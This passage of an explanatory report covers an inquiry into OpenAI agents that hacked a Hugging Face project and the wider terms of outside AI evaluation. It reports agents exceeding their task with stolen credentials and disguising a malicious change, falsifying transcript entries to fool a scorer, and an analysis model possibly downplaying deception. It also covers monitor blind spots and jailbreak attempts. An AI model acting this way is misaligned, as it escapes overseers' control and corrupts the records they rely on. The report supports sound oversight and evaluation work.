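| Count agents interested in tampering with their transcripts | At least 20% | Earlier searches with looser criteria gave about 50% |
| Find transcripts with falsified entries | 96 | The search had missed several cases |
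| Work out when each action took place | Typical error of 12 seconds where known times were close together | A few estimates were far off, the worst by about nine hours |

The last task, estimating times, went best and was also the easiest to check. The investigators hid a known time, had the software estimate it, and compared the two. They did this about 139,000 times. They had no known answer to compare against when the question was whether an agent had meant to deceive someone.

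Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues think that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes. But they say that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI.

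### A sympathetic reader

Sol's mistakes also tended to favour the agents it was reading about. During the attack, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it sound harmless. In its summary, Sol did not clearly describe this as malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another analysis agent suggested that the first review might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the message board had approved it, though their approval did not make it less malicious.

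Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was above all "very credulous" (*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*). He and his colleagues worry that it made the agents' reasoning, and perhaps their coordination, look better than it was.

This bias affects some findings more than others. The investigators could count the messages on the board with ordinary software, so a credulous reader makes little difference to that figure. The bias matters more for their finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people, because that finding depends on Sol recognising deception even when the agent had given a plausible reason for it. The report's reassuring findings warrant more caution than its alarming ones.

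Sol may also have deliberately misled the investigators. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and 122 transcripts in the final batch were theirs. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in Sol's analysis, but they aren't confident they would have caught one. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt had no strong reason to think Sol would sabotage the inquiry, but he expects that such trust probably won't be justified in future. In a thread archived by The Code, one investigator said the group had still gained a pretty good overall understanding of the agents' reasoning on some important topics.

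### When the record itself is false

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained falsified entries. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so some of them developed ways to falsify them. In one case, a command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST".

Every falsification the investigators found was a small, obvious test like this one. Better falsifications would be harder to notice, so the investigators can't rule out that they missed some. They argue that agents would have needed many attempts to get from crude tests to a forgery that left no trace, and that some of the attempts in between should have shown up. This argument is sensible, but the investigators relied on Sol to look for those attempts too. Sol's first search for deception missed all the falsifications, and a later, dedicated search still missed one by the agent that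 had set up the message board.

The chains of thought helped here too, because agents often described a test in their reasoning next to the false entry. A search found no attempts to disguise the reasoning. Investigators who saw only the tool calls and their results might have accepted some false results as true. Reading the reasoning may help less with newer models, since GPT-6 Astra has much more control over what it writes there.

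The message board could have been altered as well. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed, and they think it unlikely that the copy was materially changed.

### What controlled tests say about AI auditors

Nobody can say what share of the agents' actions in July Sol found, because nobody has a complete list of them. Researchers can measure such a share only when they know the right answers in advance. Sheshadri and colleagues did, because they had trained the behaviours into their models themselves. Even with its best tool, their auditing agent missed about four in ten.

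That figure doesn't apply directly to the Hugging Face inquiry. The auditing agent was a small model and had to provoke a behaviour before detecting it, whereas Sol had transcripts that already contained the behaviour.

AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra as a monitor is a closer match, because Astra also had to read records of agents that had broken rules. Astra missed far more violations when it could read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. If Sol has the same weakness, it may have overlooked some violations because it had read the agents' justifications for them. The investigators could have tested this by running some searches both with and without the agents' reasoning.

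A high miss rate matters most for rare events. Suppose that three of the 1,300 transcripts contained a serious attempt to deceive people, and a search misses half of such cases. If the misses are independent, the search would miss all three about one time in eight. If the same sort of excuse tends to get past the search every time, the chance is higher. Wijk and colleagues say that their searches can't rule out much clearer cases of deception, especially if there were only a few.

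Adding more AI readers may not solve the problem if they all miss the same things. Li and colleagues' jury of three models failed to reject most of the incorrect analyses it was given. Investigators would have a better check if they hid invented cases among the real transcripts and counted how many the AI readers found, much as a fairness auditor can include questions whose answers it already knows. This would let them estimate how much the readers miss, though only for cases that resemble the invented ones.

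### Was the inquiry independent?

The Indian Express reported that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the inquiry, restricted it to a single week of activity and given the researchers only a few days of access. The newspaper concluded that the public might not have the full story. Other critics refused to call the inquiry independent because OpenAI could redact the report, supplied the computing power and would decide whether to invite the same researchers back after the next incident.

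The investigators concede that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the inquiry's general scope and terms, and that it commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone. They knew the report might discourage companies from letting outsiders investigate serious incidents, and they say this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

They nevertheless stand by their conclusions and call the inquiry a strong precedent. They found OpenAI very forthcoming, and it provided more data when they asked. Greenblatt (2026) calls the sharing of some 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning "an excellent precedent" in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary for Redwood.

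The critics are right about the scope. OpenAI excluded some of the questions on which it had the most to lose, such as how its training had produced this behaviour and whether its safeguards worked. OpenAI's own report covers the whole two months in less depth, and the investigators neither saw it before publication nor checked its claims. The public therefore has to rely on the company's account of most of the events outside the chosen week.

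But limits on the questions don't make the answers unreliable, because the investigators read raw evidence, tested how complete it was and published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. Their report is strong evidence that hundreds of agents knowingly went beyond their task and worked together to do it. It is weaker evidence on how often the agents tried to deceive people, and it can't show whether the company has fixed the problem.

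Whether the inquiry becomes a precedent depends on what companies agree to next. In November, Mother Jones criticised OpenAI for giving four outside assessors very different amounts of time and access. The terms had varied even during the summer. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, by Soni and Mehraj, describes a separate review of OpenAI's internal monitoring system that METR and Redwood carried out from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. Readers of the Hugging Face report at least know that OpenAI removed some details of how the main model was trained and used, whereas METR and Redwood were not free to disclose in the October summary what OpenAI had redacted.

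## Who decides what outsiders may see, test and publish?

OpenAI could give its outside reviewers such different terms because developers largely write their own rules of access. Customers accept the developer's terms of use, and invited evaluators sign a contract with it. Governments have begun to override these rules, but only in a few places.

### Testing without an invitation

Suppose the hospital engineer suspects that the filter on her assistant is easy to bypass, and tries 200 wordings of her request for an exploit until one works. The provider would want to know about the gap, but she has probably broken the terms of use by finding it. OpenAI's terms have long forbidden customers to bypass its safety measures or reverse-engineer its models, and Anthropic's usage policy has allowed jailbreaking only with the company's permission.

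Companies can enforce such rules by suspending accounts. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it warned some users who had tried to make the model reveal its hidden chain of thought. It told them they could lose access for further violations. Ars Technica reported that one of these users was Marco Figueroa, who ran Mozilla's programme for rewarding people who find flaws in AI systems. He complained that the warning hindered his safety research.

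A researcher who loses an account can't repeat earlier tests or check whether the company has fixed a fault. Researchers can't count on leniency, because a company may struggle to tell them apart from the people it wants to stop. Someone who collects thousands of answers to check whether the company has substituted a different model may look much like a rival that collects them to train its own.

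Approved-user programmes solve this problem for the people a company chooses to admit. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given selected researchers free use of their models, and their vetted tiers for cybersecurity and biology relax some filters. But the company may restrict what these users publish. In July 2025 OpenAI offered selected participants $25,000 for a single prompt that would get its ChatGPT agent past the biology safeguards on ten questions. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings.

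### The safe harbour proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published by Shayne Longpre and colleagues in March 2024, proposes that developers make two promises to people who do safety research in good faith. The first is a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue researchers who followed its rules for disclosing flaws, and the second is a technical safe harbour, under which it would not suspend their accounts. Researchers need both because a company that has promised not to sue can still end a project by closing an account.

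Longpre and colleagues also worried that companies would favour friendly researchers. They suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vet applicants, or that companies could give reasons for suspensions and hear appeals.

Attackers might pose as researchers. The promises would not protect anyone who ignored the disclosure rules, but a company might discover the deception only after the damage was done. That risk is a good reason to vet people in advance for the most dangerous subjects, but a weaker reason to threaten someone who tests a chatbot for political bias.

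A US copyright decision later that year showed why the developers' own promises matter. Researchers had asked for an exemption from the federal ban on bypassing digital locks so that they could test AI systems for bias and other faults. The Copyright Office recommended against the exemption because the obstacles they described came mostly from companies' control of their own platforms rather than the ban, so an exemption would not, for example, have restored a suspended account.

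Developers have since adopted parts of the proposal. Several pay people who report flaws, through programs called bug bounties, and promise not to sue participants who follow the rules. Those rules can be narrow. OpenAI's first bug bounty, which opened in 2023, excluded jailbreaks.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, includes a broader promise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and Meta refused. Signatories agree not to retaliate against outside evaluators, by legal or technical means, for their tests or publications. In return, evaluators must meet several conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. The company can normally delay publication by up to 30 working days.

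This comes close to what Longpre and colleagues wanted, but it protects only evaluators to whom a company has granted access under its own published criteria. It would not help an engineer who started testing from her chat window without asking anyone.

### What invited evaluators accept

A developer can offer an invited evaluator far better access to a model in exchange for control over what the evaluator publishes. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied raw chains of thought, the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post about the results. A month earlier, METR had published its report on four companies, none of which had the right to approve the whole text. Readers therefore need to know the terms behind each report,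 even when they trust the evaluator.

The company also decides what outsiders test, and when. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence to them. Such checks are useful, but a company that chooses which claims outsiders test can leave out the ones it is least sure of.

Timing limited outside testing of GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the safeguards, and that its own campaign with external testers confirmed the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test that version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. The external testers'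 results are also some evidence, but the public learned of them from OpenAI.

### The September pledges

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders much more access. Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to host embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer's premises or systems for a period. He said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and promised "employee-like access". Days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors.

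Neither phrase has a fixed meaning, but two proposals from that autumn suggest what the companies might have to provide. On 21 September, GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock, Casper and others. The paper argues that tests through an external interface miss risks that depend on how a company uses and governs its models internally. It recommends that embedded evaluators cover at least three areas: how the company monitors its own agents, what security controls and permissions those agents have, and whether its models are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intend. It also recommends that the work be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns.

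In October, METR followed with a proposal to survey misalignment broadly and work out the worst that a developer's agents might plausibly do. Mother Jones reports that, for experiments on unreleased models, METR thought evaluators should ideally get much the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee working on similar problems, including training code and the company's simulation tools. According to thezvi, METR also asked to analyse incidents inside the company and gave the Hugging Face break-in as its example.

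METR's standard is more useful than "employee-like access" because it bases access on the question being investigated. Employees' access depends on their jobs, and a payroll clerk can't read a model's chain of thought. Evaluators who want to know whether training rewarded cheating should get the same access as an OpenAI researcher investigating that question.

### The argument over editorial control

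While METR was setting out what it needed, the companies were negotiating over what evaluators could publish. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take what they learned to a rival. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

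These fears are reasonable, since an embedded evaluator may learn things that a competitor would pay a great deal to know. But the precautions have drawbacks. Employees may speak less freely to an evaluator when a colleague is in the room, and evaluators who can work at only one company will find it harder to notice that its safeguards are unusually weak.

Trade secrets can also be facts that readers need to judge a risk. METR's finding in the spring that reasoning monitors were likely to work relied partly on private information about the architecture of the companies' models. If a company removed every detail of its architecture from a report, readers could no longer judge whether its monitors had any reasoning to read. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this kind of overlap between trade secrets and risk information leads to arguments and redactions.

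Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while the two sides got used to working together. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

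One of Reuters' sources said that by 8 October the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have changed, so the contracts may not include the earlier demands.

Anthropic's distinction between old and new evaluators could matter for Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. In September, Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator but said it had not yet decided what Faculty could see or how it would report. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new evaluator, it could refuse to approve a report, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

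Reuters also saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, but their effect on an evaluator depends on who decides what counts as confidential, and nearly everything inside an AI company could qualify.

More than 200 researchers, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, have signed the evaluators' own list of minimum conditions, which includes independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, pointed out that a company can influence evaluators without editing their reports, because the evaluators know their access "comes at a cost".

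### Four agreements with OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Apollo studies whether models scheme against their developers, Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI behaviour, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability.

The table compares the terms. "Not stated" means that OpenAI's description of that assessment gives no specific term. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

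| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | Not stated | Six weeks from early December | Not stated |
| Models | Selected public and unreleased models, and checkpoints | Checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A handful, at least one of them internal-only, with raw chains of thought | Internals of models, including during training |
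| Documents and records | Relevant training data, test results, flagged behaviour, records of changes to training | Transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | Selected alignment tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | Not stated |
| Staff contact | Approved employees; others only with OpenAI's involvement | Not stated | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
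| Publication | Two reports, after redaction | Findings, after redaction | One report, after redaction, with nothing on internal-only models | Findings as the work proceeds |

Apollo has the longest stated engagement and the most detailed brief. Its team of six will test four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that any reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. The last claim depends on chains of thought, so Apollo may learn whether OpenAI's newest models still write down enough of their reasoning for anyone to monitor.

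Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI can redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot redact material merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

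The rule on conversations is stricter. If an employee tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. The rule helps keep Apollo from publishing rumors as fact, but it also gives OpenAI a say over whether Apollo can publish facts that nobody wrote down.

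Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access will not be comparable to an employee's. During the six-week pilot, Transluce will study the tests that OpenAI uses to catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, so that readers can at least see where the gaps are. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve each member of the team.

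The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could keep a lot from the public. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed dangerous behaviour in a similar model, it could not publish that result. It could still tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings and hears disputes that OpenAI's executives can't settle. The committee has authority, but it is part of OpenAI's own governance.

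Goodfire's assessment is the least like an outside check. OpenAI says the primary audience is its own researchers, and Goodfire will help them debug training runs. Thezvi calls this close to contract work. OpenAI may well build safer models with Goodfire's help, but a customer or regulator will learn little from the assessment unless Goodfire's publications are detailed.

### How far the agreements fall short

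METR's agreement with OpenAI covers only misaligned behaviour in one very large training run. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that this scope is "less expansive" than the broad survey METR proposed in October. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on the two sides agreeing what it will cover.

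Some of GovAI's recommendations are closer to being met. The four assessments cover alignment and, to some extent, monitoring, and Apollo's two reports in four months would come close to quarterly publication. However, none of the published descriptions covers the security controls and permissions of internal agents as a separate subject, although weak controls let the agents reach Hugging Face in July. Pilots of six weeks or four months also fall short of continuous assessment.

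Many of the critics focused on access to employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, noted that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. An assessor who doesn't know a test exists can't ask for its results, however readily OpenAI grants requests.

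The three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed were harsher. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, and he accused the company of quietly walking back "an awkward overpromise". Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors bargaining with OpenAI for small improvements in access during his last week there. He said he asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all after Altman's public commitment. All three have a dispute with the company, but they know from working there what employee-level access would involve. Thezvi adds that none of the assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

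OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can ask the company to confirm what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

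ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI executives signed with President Trump in September. The one-page accord calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how to do it, so the November agreements may well satisfy it. They give evaluators less access than Altman promised but much more than most had before, especially by letting them read training records. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment early in 2027, and its terms should show whether OpenAI was starting small or had already given as much access as it meant to.

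### Europe: access without the developer's consent

The EU's AI Act lets one outsider, the European Commission, examine general-purpose AI models without the provider's invitation. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that providers must keep and any other information it needs to check their compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model when that information isn't enough or when it wants to investigate large-scale risks across the EU, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientific experts.

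For such an evaluation, the Commission can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Act does not mention raw reasoning, filters or activations, but the wording seems broad enough to cover all three if the Commission can explain why it needs them. A provider might still dispute what is "appropriate". The Commission can also appoint independent experts, who could then examine a model on the Commission's authority without having to stay on good terms with the developer.

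A provider that refuses access or information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. The public may not learn much from an evaluation, because the Commission must protect the provider's trade secrets.

The Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, is more explicit about reasoning. For models that pose the most serious risks, signatories agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to three things after release:

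- the most capable version on the market
- its chains of thought, where they exist
- the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, and its chains of thought

This is much closer to what an evaluator needs than a customer's account. With the third item, a tester could tell a weak model from a strong one behind a filter. But the company selects the evaluators, and it can skip the evaluation for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already fully assessed. The Code also doesn't specify "raw" chains of thought, so a company might try to offer summaries instead. Evaluators are entitled only to "appropriate" access to the model's internals, which Charnock and colleagues have tried to define.

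Signatories of the Code must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, including any information that bears on how well its safeguards work. One of the Code's examples of such information is a chain of thought that has become less legible to humans. Signatories don't have to keep their models' reasoning legible, but if the press accounts of GPT-6 Astra's design are right, OpenAI should have reported this kind of change. The public might not hear of it, because companies have to publish only a summary of these reports, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

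### California and New York: reports written by the developer

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report that includes the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that involved none can comply by disclosing that. Developers can also redact trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the secrets.

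SB 53 also requires developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries cover models that the public never sees, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face agents. But the law gives neither state officials nor outside evaluators a right to inspect a model's raw reasoning, its unfiltered version or its internals.

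The duty to report a "critical safety incident" is narrow as well. It covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The definition of such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
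3. Developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

The break-in at Hugging Face is not known to have caused any death or injury, so it could plausibly count only as the fourth kind of incident. Some agents falsified entries in their transcripts to fool a scorer, in exercises designed to test hacking rather than deception. A lawyer could argue that they were trying to subvert monitoring. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that such crude falsifications did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack.

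SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to act. It doesn't protect reports to an outside evaluator. It probably doesn't cover the embedded evaluators either, because they work for someone else. This helps explain why they ask for protection from retaliation in their open letter.

New York's RAISE Act similarly requires developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents, but within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. These duties don't entitle anyone to inspect a model's internals or read its reasoning. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

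California has turned to older law. On the day OpenAI announced its four assessors, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack, which he called one of 80 known incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

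Bonta also claims that nobody knows the true extent of the violations because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has found, and points to the detailed technical and independent reports it has published since the attack.

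The lawsuit could give the state much more information than SB 53 does. Each side in a civil case can demand relevant records from the other, so Bonta's office could ask for monitoring logs, internal messages and raw chains of thought, including those from outside the week the Hugging Face investigators were allowed to study. OpenAI could object to some requests and ask the judge to seal the most sensitive material. The judge would then decide what the state could read and what the public could see.

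## Can access be restricted and still let outsiders check?

A judge deciding what California may read will have to take OpenAI's reasons for secrecy seriously, because some of the secrecy protects the public as well as the company.

### The case for restriction

A developer can close an account, tighten a filter or withdraw a product, but these measures work only while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Someone who steals the weights can remove the filters, retrain the model to stop refusing, and pass on copies that the developer can't take back. The theft would also defeat tiered access, since Fable and Mythos share the same weights.

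Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have had research stolen, and expect that many other thefts never became public. They don't attribute the reported thefts to evaluators. Still, each organisation that holds a copy gives thieves another place to break into, and a small nonprofit probably can't afford the same security as a developer.

Evaluators who visit several companies may also pass know-how between them without meaning to. Casper and colleagues answer that employees may pose a greater risk, since developers regularly recruit researchers from their competitors.

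Users also have reason to want access restricted, because the records of real use are their conversations. One of these, the hospital engineer's request, describes an unrepaired flaw in a hospital's software. Brundage and colleagues add that privacy law limits access to some datasets and export controls may stop a company from showing certain material to foreign nationals.

Evaluators need some secrecy too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators have to protect held-out tests, the questions they keep from developers so that no model can be trained on them.

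### Which access creates which danger

The table draws mainly on Charnock and colleagues and on Brundage and colleagues.

| Access | Main danger | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Rivals train a model on them | Any customer can already collect answers |
| Raw chains of thought | Rivals get better training material | Three of four small models learned best from raw reasoning in Bhambri and colleagues' study |
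| A version without refusals or filters | A dishonest evaluator, or someone with a stolen login, gets dangerous help | The version exists to comply with such requests |
| Filter scores and settings | Attackers learn how to get past the filter | Government testers have used them to find weaknesses |
| Word probabilities | Rivals learn the model's size and design | Researchers have recovered such details |
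| Activations and gradients | Rivals reconstruct some of the weights | Researchers have demonstrated this on some models |
| A copy of the weights | Every safeguard fails at once | Thieves have taken other research from developers |
| Training data, logs and staff | Methods and private conversations leak | These records contain both |

Charnock and colleagues think white-box access carries the greatest security risks, but black-box access can also be dangerous. A malicious evaluator with only black-box access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests could immediately use it for a cyberattack.

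Keeping the weights on the developer's servers isn't always enough either. Casper and colleagues note that a small subset of the weights would reveal little, while other information could let an auditor work the weights out. Much of a language model's calculation consists of steps like this:

y = Wx

Here x is the list of numbers that enters the step, W is a grid of weights, and y is the result. An auditor who sees enough independent pairs of x and y can solve for W. In a model such as Llama 3.3 70B, where x can contain 8,192 numbers, 8,192 pairs would be enough in principle. The model produces a pair for every token, so a document of about 6,000 words could supply them. Rounding would make the answer less exact, and a full model has many such grids, but the developer would still have a fair objection to sharing the pairs. Casper and colleagues want a process for settling such objections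 case by case.

### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Developers and outside evaluators can negotiate from Charnock and colleagues' three access levels, AL1 to AL3. AL1 includes chains of thought, a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, the ability to switch filters off, and at least 20 working days. AL2 adds word probabilities, the filters' responses and retraining on the evaluator's own data, and would suit a model that is much more capable than earlier ones. AL3 adds activations, gradients, a detailed breakdown of the training data and the developer's full test reports.

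The researchers consider AL2 clearly feasible for companies. In January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access to a closed model, though Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI may change that.

An access level describes what evaluators receive, but readers also need to know how far they can rely on the findings. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. The costs are their own rough estimates.

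| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can detect | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Most of what the company tells them |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Careless safety work; selective reporting of good results | That the areas they sampled are typical and nobody is deceiving them |
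| AAL-3 | Years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has invented a way to cheat that experts don't know |

In January only AAL-1 was achievable. The researchers thought AAL-2 was possible by mid-2026, AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027 and AAL-4 perhaps late that year, each only with serious investment. AAL-4 would involve unannounced inspections and destroying sample chips to look for tampering. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know this work well and stand to gain from demand for it.

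Apollo spent four months at OpenAI with access to training records and interviews, which is closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1. Even at AAL-2, auditors are unlikely to catch fraud.

### Working on the developer's premises

Auditors can study a model's internals without taking away a copy of its weights. In one arrangement that Casper and colleagues describe, auditors write their programs using a mock version of the model and send them to the developer, which runs them on the real one. In another, auditors work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities.

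Brundage and colleagues borrow further safeguards from company takeovers, where a "clean team" reads a rival's secrets but takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. Auditors might use monitored laptops issued by the company, divide the sensitive material among themselves, and face professional penalties for leaks.

On-site auditors can investigate an unexpected finding the same day. The Hugging Face investigators did this at OpenAI and found gaps in their own evidence. But the company owns the building and the computers, so auditors have to trust that they are seeing the real model and the complete records. Random samples of the logs help, as does compute accounting, or tracking how a company used its computing power, because a large amount of unexplained use might point to an undisclosed model.

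Confidentiality agreements protect the company more than the public. Financial auditors sign them too, but they also work under independence laws that regulators enforce. Casper and colleagues doubt that, without outside legal structures, AI companies could hold visiting auditors to their promises as firmly as they hold employees.

### A test that neither side can read

In August 2026 Google announced a trial meant to end a long-standing trade-off in AI evaluation. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), either evaluators had to give the developer their test questions or the developer had to give evaluators its model's weights. The trial used a secure enclave, a computing environment whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it.

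Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out how it works:

1. One party starts the enclave. A secret key built into the chip signs a fingerprint of all the software running there.
2. Both parties check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the software they agreed on.
3. The developer uploads its weights and the evaluator uploads its questions. Each side reviews the other's code, parts of which may be hidden, and approves it.
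4. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever the parties chose.

The hidden parts of the code may use only approved operations, such as adding numbers, none of which can send data out.

AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The evaluators never saw the weights, and Google DeepMind never saw the questions or the answers, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote PySyft.

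A score from such a test is more trustworthy because the model can't have memorised the questions. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. A developer also can't prepare special answers, as Meta did for the Japanese regulators' searches, if it can't see the questions. But the model might still recognise that it is being tested, and the evaluators in this trial saw only its answers.

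Users of this design normally have to trust that the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company won't conspire. Here Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the signature. Its engineers also found it too hard to rebuild the model from open-source parts, so some of Google's code ran without outside inspection. AVERI knew this and accepted it. A fingerprint of the software also doesn't show that the weights Google uploaded are the ones its customers use.

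Testing AI models inside secure enclaves has advanced a long way since 2024, when Anthropic and AISI tried it on GPT-2, an old public model, with five rows of biology questions. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has also worked with OpenMined to let outsiders run tests on a private training dataset, so enclaves and similar tools could extend to "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to information beyond the model itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that secure evaluations were one to four years away, but said it was unclear how well the chips used for them would resist attack.

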